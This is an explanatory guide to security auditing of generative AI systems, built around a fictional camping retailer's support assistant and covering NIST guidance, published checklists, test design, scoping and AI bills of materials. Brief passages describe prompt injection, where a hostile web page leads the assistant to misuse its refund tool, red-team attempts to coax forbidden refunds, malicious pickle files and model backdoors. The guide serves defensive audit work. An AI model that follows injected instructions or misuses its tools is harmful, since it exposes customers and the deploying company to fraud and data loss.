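# Auditing generative AI pipelines, plugins and artifacts for unauthorised access, malware and known vulnerabilities

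## What the audit covers and where the task comes from

In a security audit of a generative AI system, the auditor systematically checks the system's components for unauthorised access, malicious code and publicly known vulnerabilities. The audit covers much more than the model, because a company that deploys a chatbot usually writes only a small share of what it runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in the Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) why third-party components are a larger problem here than in older software. Training data may be too large for people to vet, and foundation models are so hard to train that many products reuse the same few. Faults may also be difficult to trace to any one supplier.

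The audit covers pipelines, plugins and artifacts. A pipeline is the series of automated steps that collects data, trains or adapts a model, packages it and deploys it. A plugin is an add-on that lets a model use outside tools or data. An artifact is any stored file the system depends on, such as model weights, datasets, configuration or software packages.

Unauthorised access covers both intrusions that have already happened and openings that no intruder has used yet. Malware is code written to do harm. A vulnerability is a flaw, usually unintentional, that an attacker can exploit, and it counts as known once it appears in a public catalogue. Unpublished flaws are outside the task, although an auditor may find one.

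### A support assistant as the worked example

Larkfield is a fictional company that sells camping equipment online. Its support assistant answers customers' questions about orders, returns and leaking tents. A customer's message first reaches a gateway library, an open-source package that passes requests to models and holds the keys needed to access them. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector database stores Larkfield's help pages in the same form and returns the closest matches. Larkfield downloaded the embedding model from a public site as a pickle file, a Python format for storing objects. Loading a pickle file runs the instructions it contains.

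The question and the matching help pages then go to a language model. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Larkfield's copy is in GGUF, a format that stores the weights in one file with settings and a template for laying out conversations. The company's engineers trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on two years of support tickets to make the answers match the house style. An inference server, the program that loads the model and computes its replies, runs on PyTorch 2.5.1, a widely used machine-learning library.

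The assistant needs plugins for anything beyond text. It has three MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. Larkfield wrote the order server, which looks up purchases and issues refunds. The vendor of Larkfield's help-desk software supplies the ticket server, and a volunteer project publishes the parcel-tracking server. The assistant also has two agent skills, which are folders of written instructions that an AI agent loads and follows. The returns skill sets out company policy. The complaints skill, which an engineer copied from a public collection, summarises angry emails and includes a Python script.

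An automated build pipeline assembles all this whenever an engineer changes the code. It downloads packages and models, retrains the adapter if there are new tickets, and packs the result into a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It then puts the image into service without further human action.

### Basic security terms

Checks on these parts rely on a few ideas from ordinary software security. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one byte changes the string. If the hash of Larkfield's GGUF file matches the one its maker published, the file is for practical purposes identical to the one the maker hashed. The maker's file could still be harmful, or an intruder could have replaced both the file and the published hash. A digital signature helps detect such a replacement. The maker signs the file with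 a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file, but that person could have stolen the key.

A dependency is a piece of software that another piece needs to run. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so the gateway library that Larkfield's engineers chose also brings in packages they didn't select. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue. An access token is a string that a program uses instead of a password. Anyone with a copy can use it until it expires or its owner cancels it.

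A false positive is a harmless item that a test flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it passes. Suppose a scanner with a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10% examines 1,000 harmless files and 10 malicious ones. It catches 9 of the malicious files, misses 1, and raises 20 false alarms. Only 9 of its 29 alarms are right, a precision of about 31%. Malicious files are rare in most collections, so even a fairly accurate scanner can leave an auditor with mostly false alarms to sort through.

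### The nine pairings

Each kind of part can suffer from each kind of problem. The table gives one hypothetical finding at Larkfield for every combination.

| | Unauthorised access | Malware | Known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A contractor who left in spring still holds a token that can start a build and publish the result. | A build step misspells a package name and installs a stranger's lookalike, which copies the pipeline's passwords. | The build software is an old release with a CVE that lets outsiders run commands on it. |
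| Plugin | The order server issues refunds to any program on the office network without checking who is asking. | The script in the complaints skill sends customers' emails to an outside address. | The parcel-tracking server depends on a web library with a published flaw. |
| Artifact | Every employee can overwrite the adapter file in shared storage. | The embedding model's pickle opens a connection to an attacker's machine on loading. | The container image includes PyTorch 2.5.1, a release with a published CVE. |

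A real incident can fall into more than one of the table's categories. For example, someone who obtains the contractor's token could use it to publish an image containing malware. An auditor still records the access and malware findings separately because they need different repairs. Larkfield would have to cancel the token and withdraw the image.

### How NIST worded the task, and reworded it

This list of objects and targets comes from one line in the April 2024 draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. A profile applies NIST's general framework for AI risk to one setting or technology, and this one consists mostly of numbered actions. The line is part of MS-2.7-001, the first action under heading 2.7, on security and resilience, in the framework's Measure (MS) function.

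Under that action in the draft, organisations were to assess a list of common security threats, audit their supply chains, and also audit "GAI systems, pipelines, plugins and other related artifacts" (GAI is generative AI) for "unauthorized access, malware, and other known vulnerabilities". This loose wording makes pipelines and plugins kinds of artifact, and malware a kind of vulnerability. The narrower meanings are more practical for an auditor, who can hash a stored file but has to trace a pipeline step by step.

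NIST withdrew the draft on 26 July 2024, when the final version replaced it. The action kept its number, its opening words ("Apply established security measures to") and all six named threats: backdoors, compromised dependencies, data breaches, eavesdropping, reverse engineering, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays or alters traffic between two parties. It also kept its closing reference to other baseline security concerns and its four risk labels, which include information security and "Value Chain and Component Integration", NIST's term for problems with third-party components.

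NIST changed the instruction to assess "risks" to one to assess the "likelihood and magnitude of vulnerabilities and threats". The meaning changed less than the wording, since the same document defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences. NIST also added to the list of threats autonomous agents, the theft of models or exposure of their weights, and three kinds of attack listed only as inference, bypass and extraction. In security usage, these roughly mean deducing private data from a model's outputs, evading its safeguards, and copying a model or its training data through repeated queries.

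The final MS-2.7-001 no longer contains either audit clause, and it does not mention pipelines, plugins, artifacts, malware or unauthorised access. An organisation that cites it today as an instruction to audit plugins is citing a withdrawn draft.

NIST made similar substitutions elsewhere in the document:

| Subject | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risks, including malware | Audit them (MG-3.1-002) | Test them (MG-3.1-002) |
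| Generative AI systems in use | Regular audits, with published findings (MG-4.2-002) | Regular monitoring, with published findings (MG-4.2-001) |
| Supplier contracts | Audit clauses, for content provenance (GV-6.1-012) | Clauses that allow evaluation of a supplier's processes and standards (GV-6.1-006) |
| Outside review | Independent external audits (GV-4.1-003) | Independent external evaluations (GV-4.1-002) |
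| Follow-up | Track recommendations from security audits (MS-2.7-011) | Track recommendations from security checks (MS-2.7-006) |

NIST removed audits from two other actions without replacing them. One had suggested regular audits of third parties for compliance with their contracts, and the other had suggested that independent experts audit models, data sources and other components. The edits are too consistent to be accidental. This is a guess, but NIST may have thought "audit" sounded like a formal engagement with an outside firm, which is a lot to ask in a voluntary guide. NIST still includes "auditing and assessment" in a list of governance tools.

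Much of the substance also survives, but it is scattered. The final MG-3.1-002 still covers malware and vulnerabilities in software and hardware. In GV-1.6-003, NIST suggests that organisations record known issues from sources such as the CVE catalogue in their inventories of AI systems, and in MS-2.7-004 it proposes the number of unauthorised access attempts as a security metric. In an appendix, NIST warns that content delivered through plugins often has "inconsistent or insufficient access control". Anyone who wants a current NIST basis for the whole audit has to assemble it from these pieces, or take criteria from other published standards.

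The profile and its parent framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), are voluntary, but a customer can make the profile's contents binding by writing them into a contract. NIST intends the framework for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. The framework is under revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The profile's action numbers follow the headings of version 1.0, so references to them would break if the successor renumbered those headings.

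### What makes it an audit

In an audit, the auditor must set criteria in advance, collect evidence, and conclude whether the evidence meets the criteria. At Larkfield, one criterion might be that only the build pipeline can replace the adapter. The auditor collects the storage permissions and the log of changes for the past 90 days, then tries to overwrite a test copy from an ordinary staff account. If the attempt succeeds, Larkfield fails the criterion, even if the log contains no sign that anyone has replaced the real adapter this way.

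The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* for companies that supply models. Under these guidelines, independent audits follow a risk-based plan and respond to significant changes. The auditor reviews that plan, the company's risk records, and the policies that set how often audits happen and which events trigger one.

People often use "audit" for activities that make up only part of one. A scan is an automated pass over files, packages or network addresses by a tool that recognises certain patterns. Its output is evidence, and somebody still has to decide whether a match is real, whether it matters for the system being audited, and what the tool failed to read. In a penetration test, people attack a running system with its owner's permission and within agreed limits. If they get in, the test proves that a way in exists,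 but if they don't, it is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because the testers had limited time and chose which routes to try.

Red-teaming of model behaviour is less closely related to the audit. NIST defines AI red-teaming as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, often in a controlled setting and together with the developers. A red team at Larkfield would try to persuade the assistant to grant a refund that company policy forbids. Those conversations could miss a malicious pickle file, because its code runs when the server loads the file, before any conversation starts. The activities overlap. NIST assigns prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, to red-teaming, but an auditor may also need it to confirm that a hostile web page can make the assistant misuse the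 order server.

### Who carries it out

Under NIST's MEASURE 1.3, assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. This allows several arrangements, and each affects what the auditor can see.

Larkfield's security team knows the system best and has access to every log, but it may have set up the permissions it is checking. An internal audit department is more independent of the engineers and normally reports to the board or a board committee, though it may need to borrow someone who can read a model file. An outside assessor has the least stake in a good result but relies on the access and documents Larkfield provides. A customer, such as a chain of campsites that wants to put the assistant on its own website, sees only what its contract entitles it to see. Without a clause of the kind in GV-6.1-006, that may be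 only Larkfield's answers to a questionnaire.

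## Published checklists and how to turn them into tests

NIST's final profile has no general audit instruction, so an auditor has to find criteria elsewhere. Several organisations publish lists of controls (measures that reduce a risk). Few of these lists can be used as tests as they are, because most leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how much is enough.

### Documents an auditor can adopt

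*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) covers all three audit targets. It recommends protecting model weights from unauthorised access, scanning models for malware, and watching vulnerability databases for flaws in machine-learning libraries. It also recommends auditing AI models periodically. NIST approved the text on 25 July 2024, a day before it published the profile with most of its audits removed, so it evidently had no agency-wide objection to the word "audit".

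MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published SAFE-AI in 2025. It links known threats against AI systems to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls.

OWASP, an open community for software security, publishes two relevant documents. The first ranks the ten main risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs), and OWASP (2026) updated it in August. Supply chain risks are fourth in the new edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. They were third in 2025, when OWASP warned in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that the documentation published with a model does not guarantee the model's origin. The second document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, is a catalogue of 191 technical requirements, with separate chapters on model supply chains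 and on MCP.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is broader. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 subject areas (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*) and comes with a 320-question questionnaire. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is supply chain guidance issued jointly with agencies in Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States. Most of its references lead to an Australian government site, so Australia's cyber agency probably wrote it.

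ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. It covers little technical security. According to OWASP's *Development-time threats*, it only briefly mentions security risks to data during development, in clause B.7.2. HITRUST, a US certification organisation, publishes AI security requirements with sample procedures for assessing them.

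| Document | Issuer | Edition or status, December 2026 | What it covers | Binding? | Can an auditor test each item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | NIST | Final, July 2024 | Developing models and building them into software | No | Partly: it names actions but few thresholds |
| SAFE-AI | MITRE | 2025 report | AI threats matched to SP 800-53 controls | No | Partly: the assessor sets the thresholds |
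| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | 2026 edition, 3 August | Ten risks, including supply chain | No | No: it describes risks and gives advice |
| AISVS | OWASP | Version 1.0, with 1.01 in development | Technical security in 12 chapters | No | Mostly, though some limits are open |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Version 1.1, mid-2026 | Governance and technical security | No, but certification is available | Varies by control |
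| AI supply-chain guidance | NCSC New Zealand and partners | Undated, refers to research from 2025 | Data, models, software, hardware and outside services | No | No: it offers questions and mitigations |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 edition | Management of AI work | No, but certification is available | Yes for processes, rarely for files |
| AI security requirements | HITRUST | Sample text available | Security of deployed AI systems | Only for organisations seeking its certification | Mostly, with sample procedures |

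As with NIST's profile, a contract can make any of the voluntary documents binding.

### Unfinished NIST documents and the EU AI Act

Two NIST projects that would suit this audit were still unfinished in December 2026. One, the *Cyber SI Profile*, will apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST accepted comments on a preliminary draft, which was called the *Cyber AI Profile*, until 30 January 2026, and held three working sessions in April and May. It was still reviewing comments in mid-November.

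The other project adapts SP 800-53 through overlays, which are selections of controls from that catalogue, each adjusted for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for organisations that adapt and use generative models, which describes Larkfield closely. By 2 December NIST had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast. The overlays will draw on SP 800-218A, so that document remains in use, although a later executive order rescinded the order that commissioned it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

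Both projects had "AI" in their names until an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. An auditor may use ideas from the drafts, but NIST could still change any requirement in them.

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duties apply to few systems so far. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for all of Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 15. For AI built into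 regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has also required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Larkfield's assistant probably falls outside both articles, since answering questions about tents is not a high-risk use and Larkfield did not build the underlying model. Even where Article 15 applies, the word "appropriate" does not set a threshold that an auditor can test against.

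### How far three requirements are from a test

Two auditors who independently apply a good test to the same evidence will reach the same result. Published requirements vary widely in how close they come to this.

NCSC New Zealand asks, "How do you ensure a model is not hiding malware?" Suppose Larkfield replies that it downloads models only from well-known publishers. One auditor could accept this, because the same guidance recommends trusted sources, while another could insist on seeing scan results. The question is a good way to start an interview, but it doesn't define a satisfactory answer.

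In SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations "scan all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues", and leave the details to each organisation's own policy. This is much closer to a test, since a model that nobody scanned clearly fails. But the auditors still have to agree on whether Larkfield's adapter counts as a model, and whether a scan that stopped with an error counts as a scan. They could also disagree about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A scanner that looks for malicious code in a file doesn't test for those, so if its log is the only evidence, one auditor might pass Larkfield and the other fail it.

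OWASP's AISVS has the most precise wording of the three: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one so that a stolen copy stops working. Both auditors would compare Larkfield's schedule with the keys' creation dates and usually agree. But a schedule of once every ten years would satisfy the wording. The auditor needs to add a maximum age, such as 90 days, and specify which keys count as agent credentials. The assistant's key to the order server should be one of them.

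OWASP also maintains a research wiki that suggests audit steps, tools and evidence for each AISVS requirement. It recommends citing requirements with the version number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbering may change.

### Broad governance lists and narrow technical ones

Some auditors would start with ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Controls Matrix, and others with AISVS. The main argument for broad lists is that they address the causes of technical faults. A technical test at Larkfield might find the departed contractor's token, which an engineer could cancel in a minute, but it wouldn't show why nobody tells the engineers when a contractor leaves. Control A&A-06 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) calls for a corrective action plan and regular reports on its progress, which make somebody accountable for both the repair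 and the process that failed.

Broad wording also lasts longer, because a narrow list needs a new edition whenever engineers adopt a new kind of component. Booth and colleagues recommended in July 2024 that organisations verify all acquired third-party components. Their recommendation covers MCP servers without any change, although Anthropic introduced MCP four months later.

The argument for narrow lists is that a company can satisfy a governance standard on paper while its safeguards don't work. Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that neither a board approving an AI policy nor a committee reviewing a risk register proves that the controls are effective. Beard works for LRQA, an assurance firm that sells this kind of testing, but the point is sound, because a policy that restricts access to the adapter doesn't show that the storage system enforces it. The drafting rules in OWASP's *Preface*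 to an earlier version of AISVS exclude subjective and aspirational guidance for this reason.

The Cloud Security Alliance compared the 247 controls in its matrix with other published lists. Bregkou reports that 145 of them have full counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 and only 5 have none. Against NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile, 18 have full counterparts and 110 have none. Bregkou says the NIST gap is expected because NIST covers infrastructure security in other publications, such as SP 800-53. The Alliance was judging its own product, and controls that cover the same subject may differ in precision. An organisation could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have no written test for most of the shared subjects.

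OWASP (2026) checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents when it ranked the risks in its new Top 10. The ranking helps an auditor decide which risks to examine first, but it isn't enough to choose between checklists, because it doesn't measure whether organisations that meet a checklist suffer fewer incidents.

For this audit, the auditor should use narrow requirements to decide what passes and fails, because the targets are specific files, permissions and software versions. Broad lists are more useful for spotting subjects the auditor has forgotten. AISVS Level 2 is a reasonable base at Larkfield. It is the middle of three levels, and OWASP recommends it as a minimum for most production systems. The auditor could then add a requirement on inspecting downloads, as well as A&A-06, so that someone follows up the findings.

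### One requirement converted into a test

HITRUST requires an organisation to inspect downloaded models, software packages, and tools such as agents and plugins before use, then act on the results. It divides this requirement into four elements, one for each of the three kinds of download and one for acting on the results. All four apply to Larkfield, which downloaded two models, many packages, a parcel-tracking server and a complaints skill.

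The requirement still does not define "inspect", "before use" or "act", so the conversion below defines them. An exception is a single case where the control did not work as the criterion requires.

| Step | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|
| Control | Larkfield inspects every downloaded model, package and plugin before use, and acts on the results. |
| Question | For each outside file in service between 1 September and 30 November 2026, did a scan of that exact file finish before first use, and did someone resolve every alert by then? |
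| Evidence to request | Storage listings, download logs, scan records with hashes and times, build and server logs, and the tickets that staff opened for alerts. |
| Test | List the outside files from storage and download logs. Compute each file's hash and find the scan record with the same hash. Compare the time the scan finished with the time of first use. Trace each alert to a dated decision. |
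| Pass condition | Every file has a completed scan with a matching hash and a verdict, finished before first use. A named person resolved every alert before first use. |
| Exception | A file with no scan record, a record for a different hash, an unfinished scan, a scan after first use, or an alert that nobody resolved in time. A missing log is also an exception. |

The auditor must not take the list of files from the scan records, because unscanned files would not appear there. Missing logs count as exceptions because otherwise Larkfield could improve its result by deleting records. If a manager approved the use of an unscanned file in advance, the auditor should still record an exception, along with the manager's name and reasons, because the file was still not scanned.

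Suppose the auditor finds 212 outside files: 2 models, 204 packages and 6 plugin files. Of these, 209 pass. The scanner timed out on the embedding model and returned no result. An engineer copied the script in the complaints skill by hand, which bypassed the scanner. The scan of one package finished two hours after a build had used that package. Because of these three exceptions, Larkfield fails the criterion.

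HITRUST suggests measuring the percentage of downloads that an organisation did not inspect before use. Larkfield's overall figure is 1.4%, but it failed to inspect half its models, a sixth of its plugin files and about 0.5% of its packages in time. The breakdown by type is more informative because the large number of packages keeps the overall figure low despite the failures elsewhere.

HITRUST also suggests testing a sample where possible. Sampling works for finding routine failures, but not rare ones. If Larkfield had failed to inspect 20 of the 204 packages, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. If it had missed just one, a sample of the same size would fail to include it 88% of the time, and one malicious package is enough to cause harm. A script can compare the hashes of all 204 packages in seconds, so the auditor has no reason to sample at that step. Sampling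 makes more sense for slow work, such as reading tickets to judge whether staff had good grounds for dismissing alerts.

This test shows only that the inspections took place. Separate tests check whether the scanner would recognise a malicious file.

### Deciding what is in scope

Before testing, the auditor and Larkfield agree in writing on which components, dates and environments the audit covers. Each criterion may need its own list of components. For example, the download test leaves out the order server, the returns skill and the adapter because Larkfield made them itself, but they still need checks for access and known vulnerabilities. The scope document should give a reason for every component left out of the entire audit. The auditor can use NCSC New Zealand's categories to check for omissions. At Larkfield, the third-party services category would remind the auditor to include the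 help-desk vendor, whose ticket server is easy to overlook because Larkfield's engineers didn't write it.

The audit period depends on the question. An auditor can check today's storage permissions in an afternoon, but needs weeks or months of records to find out whether a control works consistently. If Larkfield deletes its build logs after 30 days, the auditor can't use them to draw a conclusion about 90 days. The audit should also cover every file in service during the period, even if Larkfield downloaded it earlier. Otherwise a period starting in September would exclude a malicious model that Larkfield downloaded in March and has run ever since.

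Retraining makes the period harder to define. Larkfield's pipeline produces a new adapter whenever it runs with new support tickets, so a single quarter could contain dozens of adapter files. Booth and colleagues recommend testing models again after they are retrained or new data sources are added. The auditor could check the version now in service and confirm that the pipeline ran the required tests on the earlier ones. The Cloud Security Alliance specifies independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. For a system that changes weekly, the scope needs to define "significant". Replacing the base model would qualify, but retraining an adapter on another week of tickets might not.

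Environments are the separate places where a system runs or where people work on it, such as engineers' laptops, the build servers, a test copy and the live service. An audit of the live service alone would miss the laptop on which an engineer first opened the complaints skill and passwords stored on the build server. The choice of criteria can also create gaps. SP 800-218A covers development, training, build and test environments but excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so an auditor who used it alone would have no criteria for the live order server and its refunds.

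Some tests are too risky to run on a live service, so the auditor uses a test copy. The result applies to the live service only if the two match. The auditor can compare file hashes, software versions and permission settings, and note any differences that would affect the test.

### What the supplier of a hosted model will show

Larkfield runs its own language model, so its auditor can open the files. If Larkfield switched to a model hosted on a supplier's machines and reached over the internet, the auditor could no longer hash the weights, scan the model file or list the packages on the inference server.

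A supplier has good security reasons to refuse access to these things. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers allow only indirect access to model weights, and suggest they consider preventing all human access. A supplier that let each customer's auditor handle the weights would create the kind of exposure the audit is meant to find.

Suppliers usually offer documents instead, which may include certificates, answers to a security questionnaire and, often under a confidentiality agreement, an independent auditor's report. These documents vary in strength. In the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme, Level 1 is the supplier's own assessment and Level 2 involves a third-party audit, as Bregkou explains. Where the supplier alone is responsible for the download requirement, HITRUST allows a customer to inherit the supplier's result in full.

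Larkfield's auditor should read such a report before relying on it. It may cover the supplier's office network but not the service that runs the model. The period it covers may end in June, so it contains no evidence about November, and it may list exceptions that the certificate doesn't mention. Many reports also depend on controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing former employees' accounts, and the auditor needs to test those controls at Larkfield.

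The auditor can still inspect Larkfield's side of the connection. They can check who can read the key for the hosted model, when the company last replaced it, and whether the account's usage log shows requests that nobody at Larkfield made. The gateway library still runs on Larkfield's machines, so the auditor can check it against known vulnerabilities. They can also examine what customer data the assistant sends to the supplier.

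Anything more depends on the contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each security practice to one party and specifies how that party will attest to it. NCSC New Zealand advises customers to make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them, and to require an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. Larkfield should ask for these terms before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. A small retailer may still have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, in which case the auditor should list the supplier's controls as attested but untested.

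## Listing the components and checking where they came from

An auditor tests only the components on the list, so anything missing from it escapes every later check. An omission can also mislead people after the audit, when new flaws are published. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, says readers should be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. Suppose Larkfield's list leaves out a web library inside the parcel-tracking server. When someone publishes a flaw in that library, Larkfield's staff will search the list, find nothing, and wrongly decide that they can ignore the flaw.

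### Building the list from several sources

The engineers can list the components from memory in an hour, but they will leave out any they have forgotten or never knew about. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that organisations may already hold supply-chain data in code repositories, development pipelines and enterprise resource planning systems, which usually include purchasing records. Each source has different gaps, so the auditor should use several.

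| Source | What the auditor collects | Example from Larkfield | What the source can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | Download commands, prompts, tool-server settings, build scripts | A script that installs eight packages directly | Anything an engineer installed by hand |
| Package lock files, which fix the exact version of each package | Package names, versions and often hashes | 196 of the 204 outside packages | Models, skills, and packages that scripts install separately |
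| Container images | Every file in the image | All 204 packages | Files that a server downloads after it starts |
| Cloud accounts | Storage, running machines, hosted services, keys | A forgotten test copy of the assistant | Accounts that staff opened privately |
| Network traffic | Outside addresses that the servers contact | Three courier companies that supply parcel data | Services that nobody used during the recording |
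| Invoices | Suppliers and subscriptions | The help-desk vendor, which supplies the ticket server | Free services and open-source software |
| Developers' machines | Local models, skills and tool settings | An older version of the complaints skill | Personal computers that the company doesn't manage |

The auditor then merges the lists. People reuse and abbreviate names, so names alone are a poor basis for matching. Files with the same hash are the same file, whatever their names. The auditor matches packages by name, version and source, and outside services by address and account. Each merged entry records where the auditor found the component.

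Entries that appear in only one source need an explanation. At Larkfield, the eight packages missing from the lock files come from the build script. Other differences are harmless. For instance, a lock file may include testing tools that never enter the container image. These tools still belong on the list, since they run on the build server and could alter the image there. CISA recommends that every list state whether it was made before, during or after the build, which helps the auditor interpret differences between sources.

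Checking one component list against another is only useful if the two come from different sources. A list generated from the lock file will be missing the same eight packages as the lock file.

When two sources are independent, the auditor can roughly estimate how many items both missed. Suppose Larkfield's engineers name 12 outside services and the network log shows 10, with 8 on both lists. The log includes two-thirds of the services the engineers named. If it includes the same share of all services, there are 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15 in total. The combined list has 14, so about one is missing. With numbers this small the estimate is crude, and it is probably too low, because a service that runs once a year is likely to be both forgotten by the engineers and absent from a month of network traffic.

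Some details will remain blank, and under CISA's guidance, whoever writes the list should state whether each one is unknown or withheld. The difference is useful to an auditor because the maker of Larkfield's language model may know exactly what data it used and refuse to disclose it, while the person who uploaded the embedding model may have kept no records. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models.

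### AI-BOM formats

The two main formats for an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), CycloneDX and SPDX, began as formats for ordinary software. A CycloneDX list that includes machine-learning models is called an ML-BOM. It lists each model as a component with a name, version, identifier, hashes and licence. The entry can also include a model card, which describes the model's training data, settings, performance and limitations.

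SPDX 3.0 splits this information into profiles, which are groups of fields for different subjects. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile covers a model's identity, licence, architecture, training and risks. A separate Dataset profile records where data came from, how its supplier collected and processed it, and whether it contains sensitive information. Either format works for this audit, so the auditor should accept whichever the supplier already uses.

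Neither format settles how much information is enough. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed 50 elements in seven groups, ranging from model hashes to system uptime. It calls them "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list can't serve as a minimum, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. They suggest a shorter core of names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and origins, plus a full list of ordinary software. That core suits a security audit better, because the auditor can check most of it against files.

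The auditor should still add some items that a list is allowed to omit. CISA allows a list to leave out files that contain no code, so the chat template and the written instructions in the returns skill could be missing. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group does not define a separate element for prompts, templates or agent skills.

A short CycloneDX entry for Larkfield's embedding model could look like this, with the long identifiers cut short:

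```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "trail-embed",
  "version": "4f1c9e2b...",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Lab" },
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/trail-embed@4f1c9e2b...",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b74c98e..." }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "properties": [
    { "name": "larkfield:file", "value": "pytorch_model.bin" },
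    { "name": "larkfield:found-in", "value": "container image, download log" },
    { "name": "larkfield:training-data", "value": "unknown" },
    { "name": "larkfield:signature", "value": "none published" }
  ]
}
```

The version here identifies one exact revision. The "purl", or package URL, combines the source, publisher, name and revision in one string that other tools can look up, for example when the auditor later matches the list against vulnerability catalogues. The properties are Larkfield's own additions, which CycloneDX permits. One gives the name of the file the hash covers, because a hash covers only one file and a model often has several.

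### How complete the generated lists are

Several tools generate AI-BOMs automatically. OWASP's generator and the research tool ALOHA read a model's page on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models (a model hub), and produce a CycloneDX list. AIGen works from a project's code and documentation and produces an SPDX list. AIBoMGen runs during training, so it can record the datasets, software environment and hashes directly, and it signs the result.

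Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each list out of 100 according to which fields it contains. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Every list got all 20 points for required fields, but these fields, such as the format name and serial number, describe the list rather than the model. The model-card fields were only 19.5% complete on average.

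| Field | Share of lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Some of the gaps may come from the way the generator extracts information, as Erfan and colleagues acknowledge. Intended use, ethical considerations and several other fields were empty in every list, although publishers often write about these subjects on their model pages. The score is also a poor guide for a security audit because none of the fields they report on is a file hash. A list could score 100 and still not let the auditor check whether the file on Larkfield's server is the one it describes.

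Information about a model's origins is even scarcer for less popular models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that publishers declared the training datasets for 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and named a base model, the existing model they had adapted, for 29.6%.

A test of *AIGen* (2026) gave better results. Its developers rated 91% of the 124 fields it generated as perfect or good. But the test covered only eight projects and measured the quality of the fields the tool filled in, whereas Erfan and colleagues counted missing fields. The tool also had trouble with model limitations, because the code and documentation often didn't mention them.

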